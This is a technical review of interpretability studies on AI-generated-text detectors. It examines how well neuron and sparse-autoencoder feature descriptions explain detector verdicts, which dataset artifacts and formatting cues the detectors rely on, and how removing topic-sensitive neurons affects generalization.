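In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied a stricter test to 300 neurons whose descriptions from OpenAI had scored at least 0.8. They collected sentences that should activate each neuron, according to its description, and sentences that shouldn't. On average, precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50. One neuron described as responding to days of the week stayed inactive on "Thursday" but was active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

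They then tested whether the neurons had the effects that their descriptions suggest. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If certain neurons represent the year, replacing their values with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". This is activation patching, but here the description predicts a particular answer, whereas flipping a BERT probe's classification doesn't require such a prediction.

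Huang and colleagues ran similar tests for numbers, verbs, times and places. They compared the neurons whose descriptions best matched each concept with random neurons, and the matched neurons did better only for numbers. Choosing neurons by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words worked much better for every concept, so neurons with the right effects existed, but the descriptions didn't identify them. Changing the answer took large groups, often hundreds of neurons, and no single neuron changed it in any of the tasks.

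Vague wording makes such tests harder. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", which leaves their scope unclear. Similarly, "pizza and related food items" may or may not include pasta. Dugan and colleagues' "punctuation marks like periods and apostrophes" has the same problem, because it isn't clear whether a response to commas would count for or against the description.

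The theory behind these swaps is called causal abstraction. According to *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), a simple model describes a network faithfully if corresponding changes to both have corresponding results. The paper shows that patching, ablation and steering all fit this framework.

Suppose our simple model of a detector is "the verdict is AI if the text has long words or bulleted lists", and we think a certain group of neurons represents long words. We start with a human text that has neither property. Copying in the group's values from a text with long words and no lists should change the verdict to "AI". Copying them from a text with lists and short words should change nothing, because neither that text nor the original has long words. If the verdict changes in both cases, the neurons also carry information about lists, or about something else the two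 donor texts share. The share of swaps with the predicted result measures how well the simple model fits.

Most evidence in a real detector adds up gradually, so it would be better to predict changes in the logit than in the verdict. Suppose we replace the short words in an essay with long ones but keep it equally formal, and the logit rises from −1 to 0.5. If copying only one neuron's value from the new version into the old one raises the logit by 0.6, that neuron accounts for 0.6 of the 1.5 points that word length adds. We can then repeat this with a version that is more formal but has words of the same length. If the neuron now contributes almost nothing, "long words" is a much better description than "formal writing".

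### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Even a perfect result may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough for a nearly exhaustive search. They found 85 parts of the network that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest. Each part had, on average, about 536 interpretations that fitted all its activations.

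For example, suppose a neuron's value is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, about 0.8 or 0.9 when only one is 1, and 2.0 when both are 1. If we count everything above 0.5 as "on", the neuron computes "at least one input is 1". If we count only values above 1.5, it computes "both inputs are 1". A network can use either as a step towards XOR, and we can't tell from the neuron's values which cut-off is right.

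Méloux and colleagues found ways to map two different algorithms for XOR onto the same network so that every swap of values had the predicted result. Swapping therefore couldn't show which algorithm the network used. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, and all these networks are far simpler than a language model, so the problem may be less severe in a real detector, though nobody has shown that it disappears.

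The tests become even easier to pass when activations can be matched to concepts in more flexible ways. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network fits any algorithm perfectly if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complicated. In experiments, such mappings predicted the results of more than 80% of swaps even in untrained networks with random weights. This doesn't happen if the mapping has to be linear. Descriptions of single neurons or SAE features avoid this extreme case because they use simple mappings, but simple mappings can still allow rival explanations, as they did for the XOR network.

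Méloux and colleagues suggest that one might accept several explanations if each predicts the network's behaviour and helps to control it. If a student wants to know which changes to an essay would have changed the verdict, two descriptions that agree on the effect of every possible change are equally good. Descriptions of a detector's neurons will rarely agree on every change. The XOR network has only four combinations of inputs, apart from a little noise, while a detector can receive any text. Two descriptions that pass the same tests on a set of essays may therefore make different predictions about other kinds of writing.

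## What detector features have turned out to respond to

Researchers have now described hundreds of detector features, but some of the descriptions have much more testing behind them than others.

| Kind | Examples | Texts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and formatting | "thorough", "potential", colons after bold headers | Peer reviews | Scores above 0.85 on snippets from the same collection; edits usually had the predicted effect |
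| Signs of a human reviewer | "I", "seem", "see" | Peer reviews | The same |
| Style and discourse | Wordy introductions, repetition, formality | COLING | Reading the most active texts, and steering; no scores |
| Topic and boilerplate | HTML attributes, software licences | COLING | Scores above 0.85; edits often missed the predicted effect |
| Topic-sensitive neurons | Units that react to words such as "cars" | Student essays | Removal changed accuracy; no written descriptions |

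### Words and formatting in peer reviews

The best-supported descriptions concern single words in peer reviews. Dugan and colleagues trained on 106,413 human-written reviews and the same number from each of two generators, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The table lists some of the most influential features of their detector SAEs and how many reviews activate each one.

| Description | Counts towards | Human reviews | Machine reviews | Score |
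|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double colons after bold section headers | GPT-4o | 11 | 54,293 | 0.860 |
| Feedback or decisions in peer review | GPT-4o | 229 | 96,612 | 0.870 |
| The word "potential" | GPT-4o | 15,012 | 92,929 | 0.884 |
| The word "thorough" | Llama | 9,606 | 79,708 | 0.892 |
| Opening square bracket in lists or strings of code | Llama | 7 | 22,541 | 0.866 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence | Human | 78,205 | 10,209 | 0.866 |
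| "Seem" when giving an opinion | Human | 59,993 | 1,133 | 0.866 |
| "See" as a pointer to another place | Human | 42,744 | 755 | 0.867 |

The header feature is active in 51% of GPT-4o's reviews and 0.01% of human ones. Its description is slightly wrong because the listed examples, such as "Significance:" in bold, have one colon, not two. The colon matters because Dugan and colleagues added bold headers to all reviews that came in several parts, to make bold type a weaker clue. Their headers had no colon, so the feature probably picks out extra headers that GPT-4o wrote. The description still scored 0.86 despite the error because the colon was marked in each snippet given to the scoring model.

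The description about decisions has a bigger problem: it is too broad, because human reviewers almost certainly mention acceptance or rejection in more than one review in 465. The feature could be a product of the prompts, which told the generators what decision each review should match. GPT-4o may have a stock way of restating that decision, which it might not use if prompted differently.

The square bracket may also come from the dataset. Human reviewers often put citations in square brackets, so the feature can't be responding to a bracket alone. The mention of lists and code suggests that Llama returned some of its answers in a programming format.

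The evidence for the word features is stronger. The feature for "potential", a word that also occurs in ordinary prose, is active in 87% of GPT-4o's reviews and 14% of human ones. The feature with the same number in the original Gemma Scope SAE has nearly the same description and also counts towards "AI". Features with the same number can be compared because the detector SAEs started as copies of the original ones. The features for "I" and "seem" match in the same way, so gemma-2-2b probably had all three before it was trained to detect machine text.

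The editing tests give further support. When a language model removed "potential" and "potentially" from reviews, another feature for these words shifted by 0.54 of its usual activation, and the other active features shifted by only 0.02 on average. The logit fell by 0.073, but the feature itself contributed only 0.016, which may be because several features respond to the same word.

Features that indicate a human reviewer often respond to personal opinions or references to a specific place in the paper. In the classifier built on the base SAE, figure references, subscripts in equations and citation numbers also count towards "human". For one first-person feature, removing the pronouns raised the logit by 0.457, ten times the feature's own contribution. First-person wording therefore seems to affect the verdict mostly through other features.

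Some of these signs may depend on what the reviewer had read. One human reviewer begins by noting that the authors' reply had addressed their concerns, and a feature that responds to comments made after such a reply counted towards "human". A generator that had seen only the submitted paper would have had no reply to mention.

### Style, discourse and topic

Kuznetsov and colleagues looked for broader properties of machine writing. Besides features 3608 and 4645, whose labels conflict, they found three features in layer 16 of gemma-2-2b that help with many kinds of text. They associate these with wordy introductions (6587), repetition (8264) and formality (14161). Others help mainly in one domain:

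- overcomplicated syntax in arXiv papers (12390)
- excessive detail in finance (6513)
- speculative connections on Reddit (4560)
- invented facts in Wikipedia articles (4773)
- an unsuitable tone in medicine (14953)

The general features worked well for finance, medicine and encyclopedia articles on computing, but less well for arXiv papers. Student essays and Yelp reviews were the hardest to detect. Kuznetsov and colleagues attribute this to prompts that led the models to write more personally.

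Nobody has scored these labels on new texts. The label "invented facts" is especially doubtful, because a small model such as gemma-2-2b often can't distinguish true claims from false ones. The feature might instead respond to a style that often accompanies invented facts, such as giving many very exact details in a row.

The repetition label is easier to check against other evidence. In COLING, feature 8264 separates text by GPT-3.5 and later models from human text almost perfectly, but it works less well for older models. Yet in RAID, GPT-2 repeats itself far more than GPT-4. This suggests that the feature responds more to restated ideas than to repeated words, though the comparison is loose because the older models in COLING are mostly different from those in RAID.

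Dugan and colleagues found some similar features in COLING. Their classifier on the fine-tuned SAE uses three features that respond to repeated words or phrases and two that respond to concluding phrases such as "In short". All five count towards "AI". This agreement makes the descriptions more plausible, but both studies used gemma-2-2b and the same dataset, so it doesn't show that the features work with other models or datasets.

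A description can also be too vague to explain a verdict. In the detector SAE's classifier for COLING, one feature for the phrase "such as" adds 0.49 to the logit on average, while another with almost the same description subtracts 1.23. Both descriptions score above 0.86. The classifier has similar opposing pairs for the word "article" and for scientific vocabulary. A student told only that "such as" had counted against an essay wouldn't know whether to use the phrase less or in a different way.

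The fine-tuned SAE's strongest "AI" feature is described as responding to phrases that AI models use to decline personal questions, such as "As an AI language model". "Disclaimers" may be a better description, because the feature was also active on "Please note that" in a Llama 3 answer about a newborn's blood tests. It contributed 2.10 to that text's total logit of 2.14, so without it the text would have been almost exactly at the cut-off. A disclaimer is a less convincing reason to flag an essay than a phrase like "As an AI language model", because human doctors write disclaimers too.

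Topic and boilerplate are most prominent in the base SAE's classifier. Code punctuation, HTML attributes, software licences and web development terms count strongly towards "AI". Dugan and colleagues suggest that classifiers built on the original model may rely more on domain than on style. That would be surprising, because those classifiers did better on texts from new sources.

The ranking method may explain this. It uses a feature's average effect, apparently only over the texts that activate it, so a feature can rank high even if it affects few texts. Software licences, for example, are rare in essays and restaurant reviews. For a human-written comment about paying cash in shops, the largest contribution towards "AI" was only 0.12, from forms of the verb "provide". The two largest towards "human" were 0.20 each, one from conversational asides such as "off topic" and the other from refund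 policies. The concern about topics still applies, since refund policies are a topic.

### Traces of how COLING was assembled

Some features respond to changes made while preparing the data. The clearest example is "URL_0", a placeholder that replaced web links in the original text. All three of Dugan and colleagues' classifiers for COLING have at least one feature that responds to such placeholders and counts towards "human". The strongest one in each classifier lowers the logit by 0.43 to 0.95 on average.

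Spaces before punctuation seem to be another trace. One "human" feature responds to contractions, and its examples include "wo", "ca" and "n't". Some language-processing programs split "won't" and "can't" this way and put a space before every comma. The strongest "human" feature in the same list, which lowers the logit by 1.56, is described as responding to commas next to line breaks or the start of a sentence. A comma with a space before it could easily have led to this odd description. Some of the human texts had probably passed through such a program before they entered COLING. One could test this by removing the extra spaces and running the detector again.

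In the classifier on the fine-tuned SAE, four features for line breaks count towards "human", while one for Markdown headings, list items and blank lines counts towards "AI". This may be partly a real difference in layout and partly a result of how each source stored its paragraphs.

Relying on these traces can lead to false accusations because ordinary writing lacks them. The constant in this classifier's formula is +0.61, so a text that activated none of the features would get a 65% probability of being machine-written. A human text must therefore contain something that lowers this probability to be classified as human. In COLING, placeholders and stray spaces help lower it, but a student's essay won't contain them.

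Kuznetsov and colleagues used RAID to look for features that respond to superficial properties or are vulnerable to attacks. They found little overlap between these and the features that mattered most to their classifier. However, feature 8689, which detects GPT-3.5 and later models, and feature 14919, which detects the Bloom family, are very sensitive to sentence length. Generators may differ in sentence length, but a user can change the length with a short instruction.

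### Neurons that respond to topic

A detector can also learn to treat a topic as a sign of authorship. Borile and Abrate (2025), in *How to Generalize the Detection of AI-Generated Text*, tried to find the neurons responsible and remove them. They fine-tuned BERT on human and machine-written student essays about car-free cities and distance learning, from a collection called DAIGT. Their neurons are feed-forward units, of which BERT has 36,864. The procedure has four steps:

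1. For each topic, find five words that are frequent in its essays but rare in the others, such as "cars".
2. At each of these words, score every neuron by its influence on the detector. The score is the neuron's activation multiplied by the average slope of the detector's output as the activation rises from zero to its actual value.
3. Keep the neurons that score high in both human and machine texts. A neuron that reacts to a topic regardless of the author is probably not a sign of authorship.
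4. Set these neurons to zero, starting with the highest score, without retraining the detector.

They removed up to 50 neurons and measured the accuracy on five sets of texts:

| Test texts | Accuracy after removal | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| DAIGT essays on other topics | 95% | 1.7 |
| HC3 (answers to questions) | 83% | 6.9 |
| XSum (news) | 89% | 3.0 |
| M4 (several domains) | 66% | 3.4 |
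| Ghostbuster (essays and news) | 76% | 2.1 |

Removing about 20 neurons was enough for gains of this size, while removing random neurons had little effect. Borile and Abrate say in their discussion that the largest gain was on new topics within DAIGT, but in their detailed results it was on HC3. When they repeated the experiment five times, the gain on HC3 averaged 5.2 points (standard deviation 2.8). With RoBERTa in place of BERT, the gain was only 0.4 points on HC3 but about 6 on M4, so the benefit also depends on the model.

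The method can lower accuracy when topic and authorship coincide. Borile and Abrate also tested it with a program that groups words by how often they occur together, without being given the real topics. Some groups matched one topic and included both human and machine essays, while others separated the human from the machine essays on the same topic. The removal raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.4 points with two groups of mixed authorship, but with two groups that separated human from machine writing, it lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on DAIGT, 5.2 on HC3 and 4.1 on XSum. It had probably removed neurons that the detector needed to recognise machine writing.

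Even the gains don't show that the neurons represented topic. Borile and Abrate report accuracy at a fixed cut-off, which can improve just because all the scores shift. If a detector labels too many HC3 answers "AI", removing any neurons that raise the score will correct some of these mistakes. The AUC would help rule this out, because it doesn't change when every score moves by the same amount. Borile and Abrate also don't describe how to choose the number of neurons without looking at the test results.

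A second way of scoring neurons adds to this doubt. It measures how well a neuron's activation at the topic words predicts the topic. Almost half of all neurons scored well, but the test is easy, since a neuron only has to react differently to words such as "cars" and "school". When Borile and Abrate removed 10,000 neurons chosen this way, more than a quarter of the total, accuracy on HC3 rose by 6.1 points. That is close to the gain from removing far fewer neurons chosen by the original method, so the improvement doesn't depend on finding a few particular neurons.

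They also found that topic neurons were most common in the early layers, while neurons important for detection were almost all in the last layers. Part of this difference may come from scoring topic neurons at the topic words and detection neurons at the CLS token. In the last layer, a feed-forward unit at another word can no longer affect the CLS vector, which is all the classifier reads. But the second scoring method, which doesn't depend on a neuron's influence on the verdict, showed a similar pattern.

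Blicharz and Grunwald cite *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues, 2026), which found that the most predictive tokens also differed substantially between domains. It used SHAP, a method that divides a classifier's output among the words of a text. An explanation that fits a detector's verdicts on news may therefore be wrong for the same detector's verdicts on essays.

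### Should a detector use formatting?

According to Dugan and colleagues, Kantamneni and colleagues recommend removing all features based on formatting. This makes sense because anyone can delete a bold header, and pasting a review into a plain text box may remove it. A person who likes such headers could also be falsely accused.

Dugan and colleagues reply that it is unclear which features count as spurious in AI detection. If machine text has the same formatting habit in many contexts, they see a good case for using it, and they would let each detector's provider decide. In the peer reviews they studied, the header feature is active almost 5,000 times as often for GPT-4o as for people, which makes it much stronger evidence of machine text than the words "potential" or "thorough". Like headers, those words are habits that a writer can delete.

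GPT-4o itself wrote the colons, so they could be evidence about a new review, whereas "URL_0" could not. But even real habits may belong to just one generator. When it wrongly flags 5% of human reviews, the detector SAE's classifier for GPT-4o catches nearly all of that model's reviews, but only 53% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 70% of those by Gemini 1.5 Pro. The base SAE's classifier was trained on the same reviews and catches almost all the reviews from both of these other models, so better clues for recognizing them were available.

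Human habits can also change. If 1% of human reviewers started writing headers like GPT-4o's, those headers would be only about 51 times as common in GPT-4o's reviews as in human ones.

### What differs between generators

The neurons that Blicharz and Grunwald selected in BERT also differ between generators, although nobody has described them in words. The generators' stable sets overlap only slightly, but the overlap is still about 24 times what chance would produce. Cohere and Mistral share the most neurons, about 21, while GPT-2 and MPT share 12. Seventeen neurons belong to the stable sets of at least three generators, and ten of these are in layer 12. The 17 include neurons 308 and 531, which had the strongest correlations with word length for two generators each.

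Layer 12 contains about a third of the stable neurons for each instruction-tuned generator, but at most 13% for the two base models, GPT-2 and MPT. Blicharz and Grunwald suggest that this layer responds to something that instruction tuning adds to a model's writing. They treat this as a working hypothesis because they have only two base models, which also differ from the other generators in age and training data.

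RAID allows a better comparison because it contains both base and chat versions of MPT and Mistral. Blicharz and Grunwald used only one version of each in this part of the study. Selecting neurons for both versions would show whether the layer-12 pattern appears within the same model family. The 17 shared neurons can't show this, because the base models share so few neurons with the others that most of the 17 must come from the instruction-tuned generators.

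A neuron's layer can still rule out some descriptions. The strongest correlations for GPT-2 and MPT came from neurons in layer 1. By then, the CLS vector has gathered information from the other tokens only once, when their hidden states reflected little more than each token and its position. A neuron there could respond to the number of long or common words, but could hardly respond to whether an argument makes sense. Being in layer 12 rules out much less. A neuron there could respond to something complex, but also to word length, because the running total can carry a simple measurement through all the layers.

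In Blicharz and Grunwald's test on unseen model families, the selected neurons kept 86 to 94% of the full probe's accuracy. If the test texts were balanced, guessing would be right half the time, and the neurons kept about 68 to 88% of the probe's accuracy above chance. Habits of a single model, such as GPT-4o's use of colons, can't explain this result. Topic is also an unlikely explanation, because RAID pairs machine texts with human ones.

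The human texts come from the same collection for every generator. If RAID's human texts contained extra spaces, a neuron that responded to those spaces would transfer to every new generator. A neuron that responded to a real difference shared by all the generators would transfer too. Neuron 531, in layer 5, is less active in texts with longer words. It could respond to short words, informal vocabulary or spelling mistakes, and its layer and presence among the shared neurons are compatible with all three.
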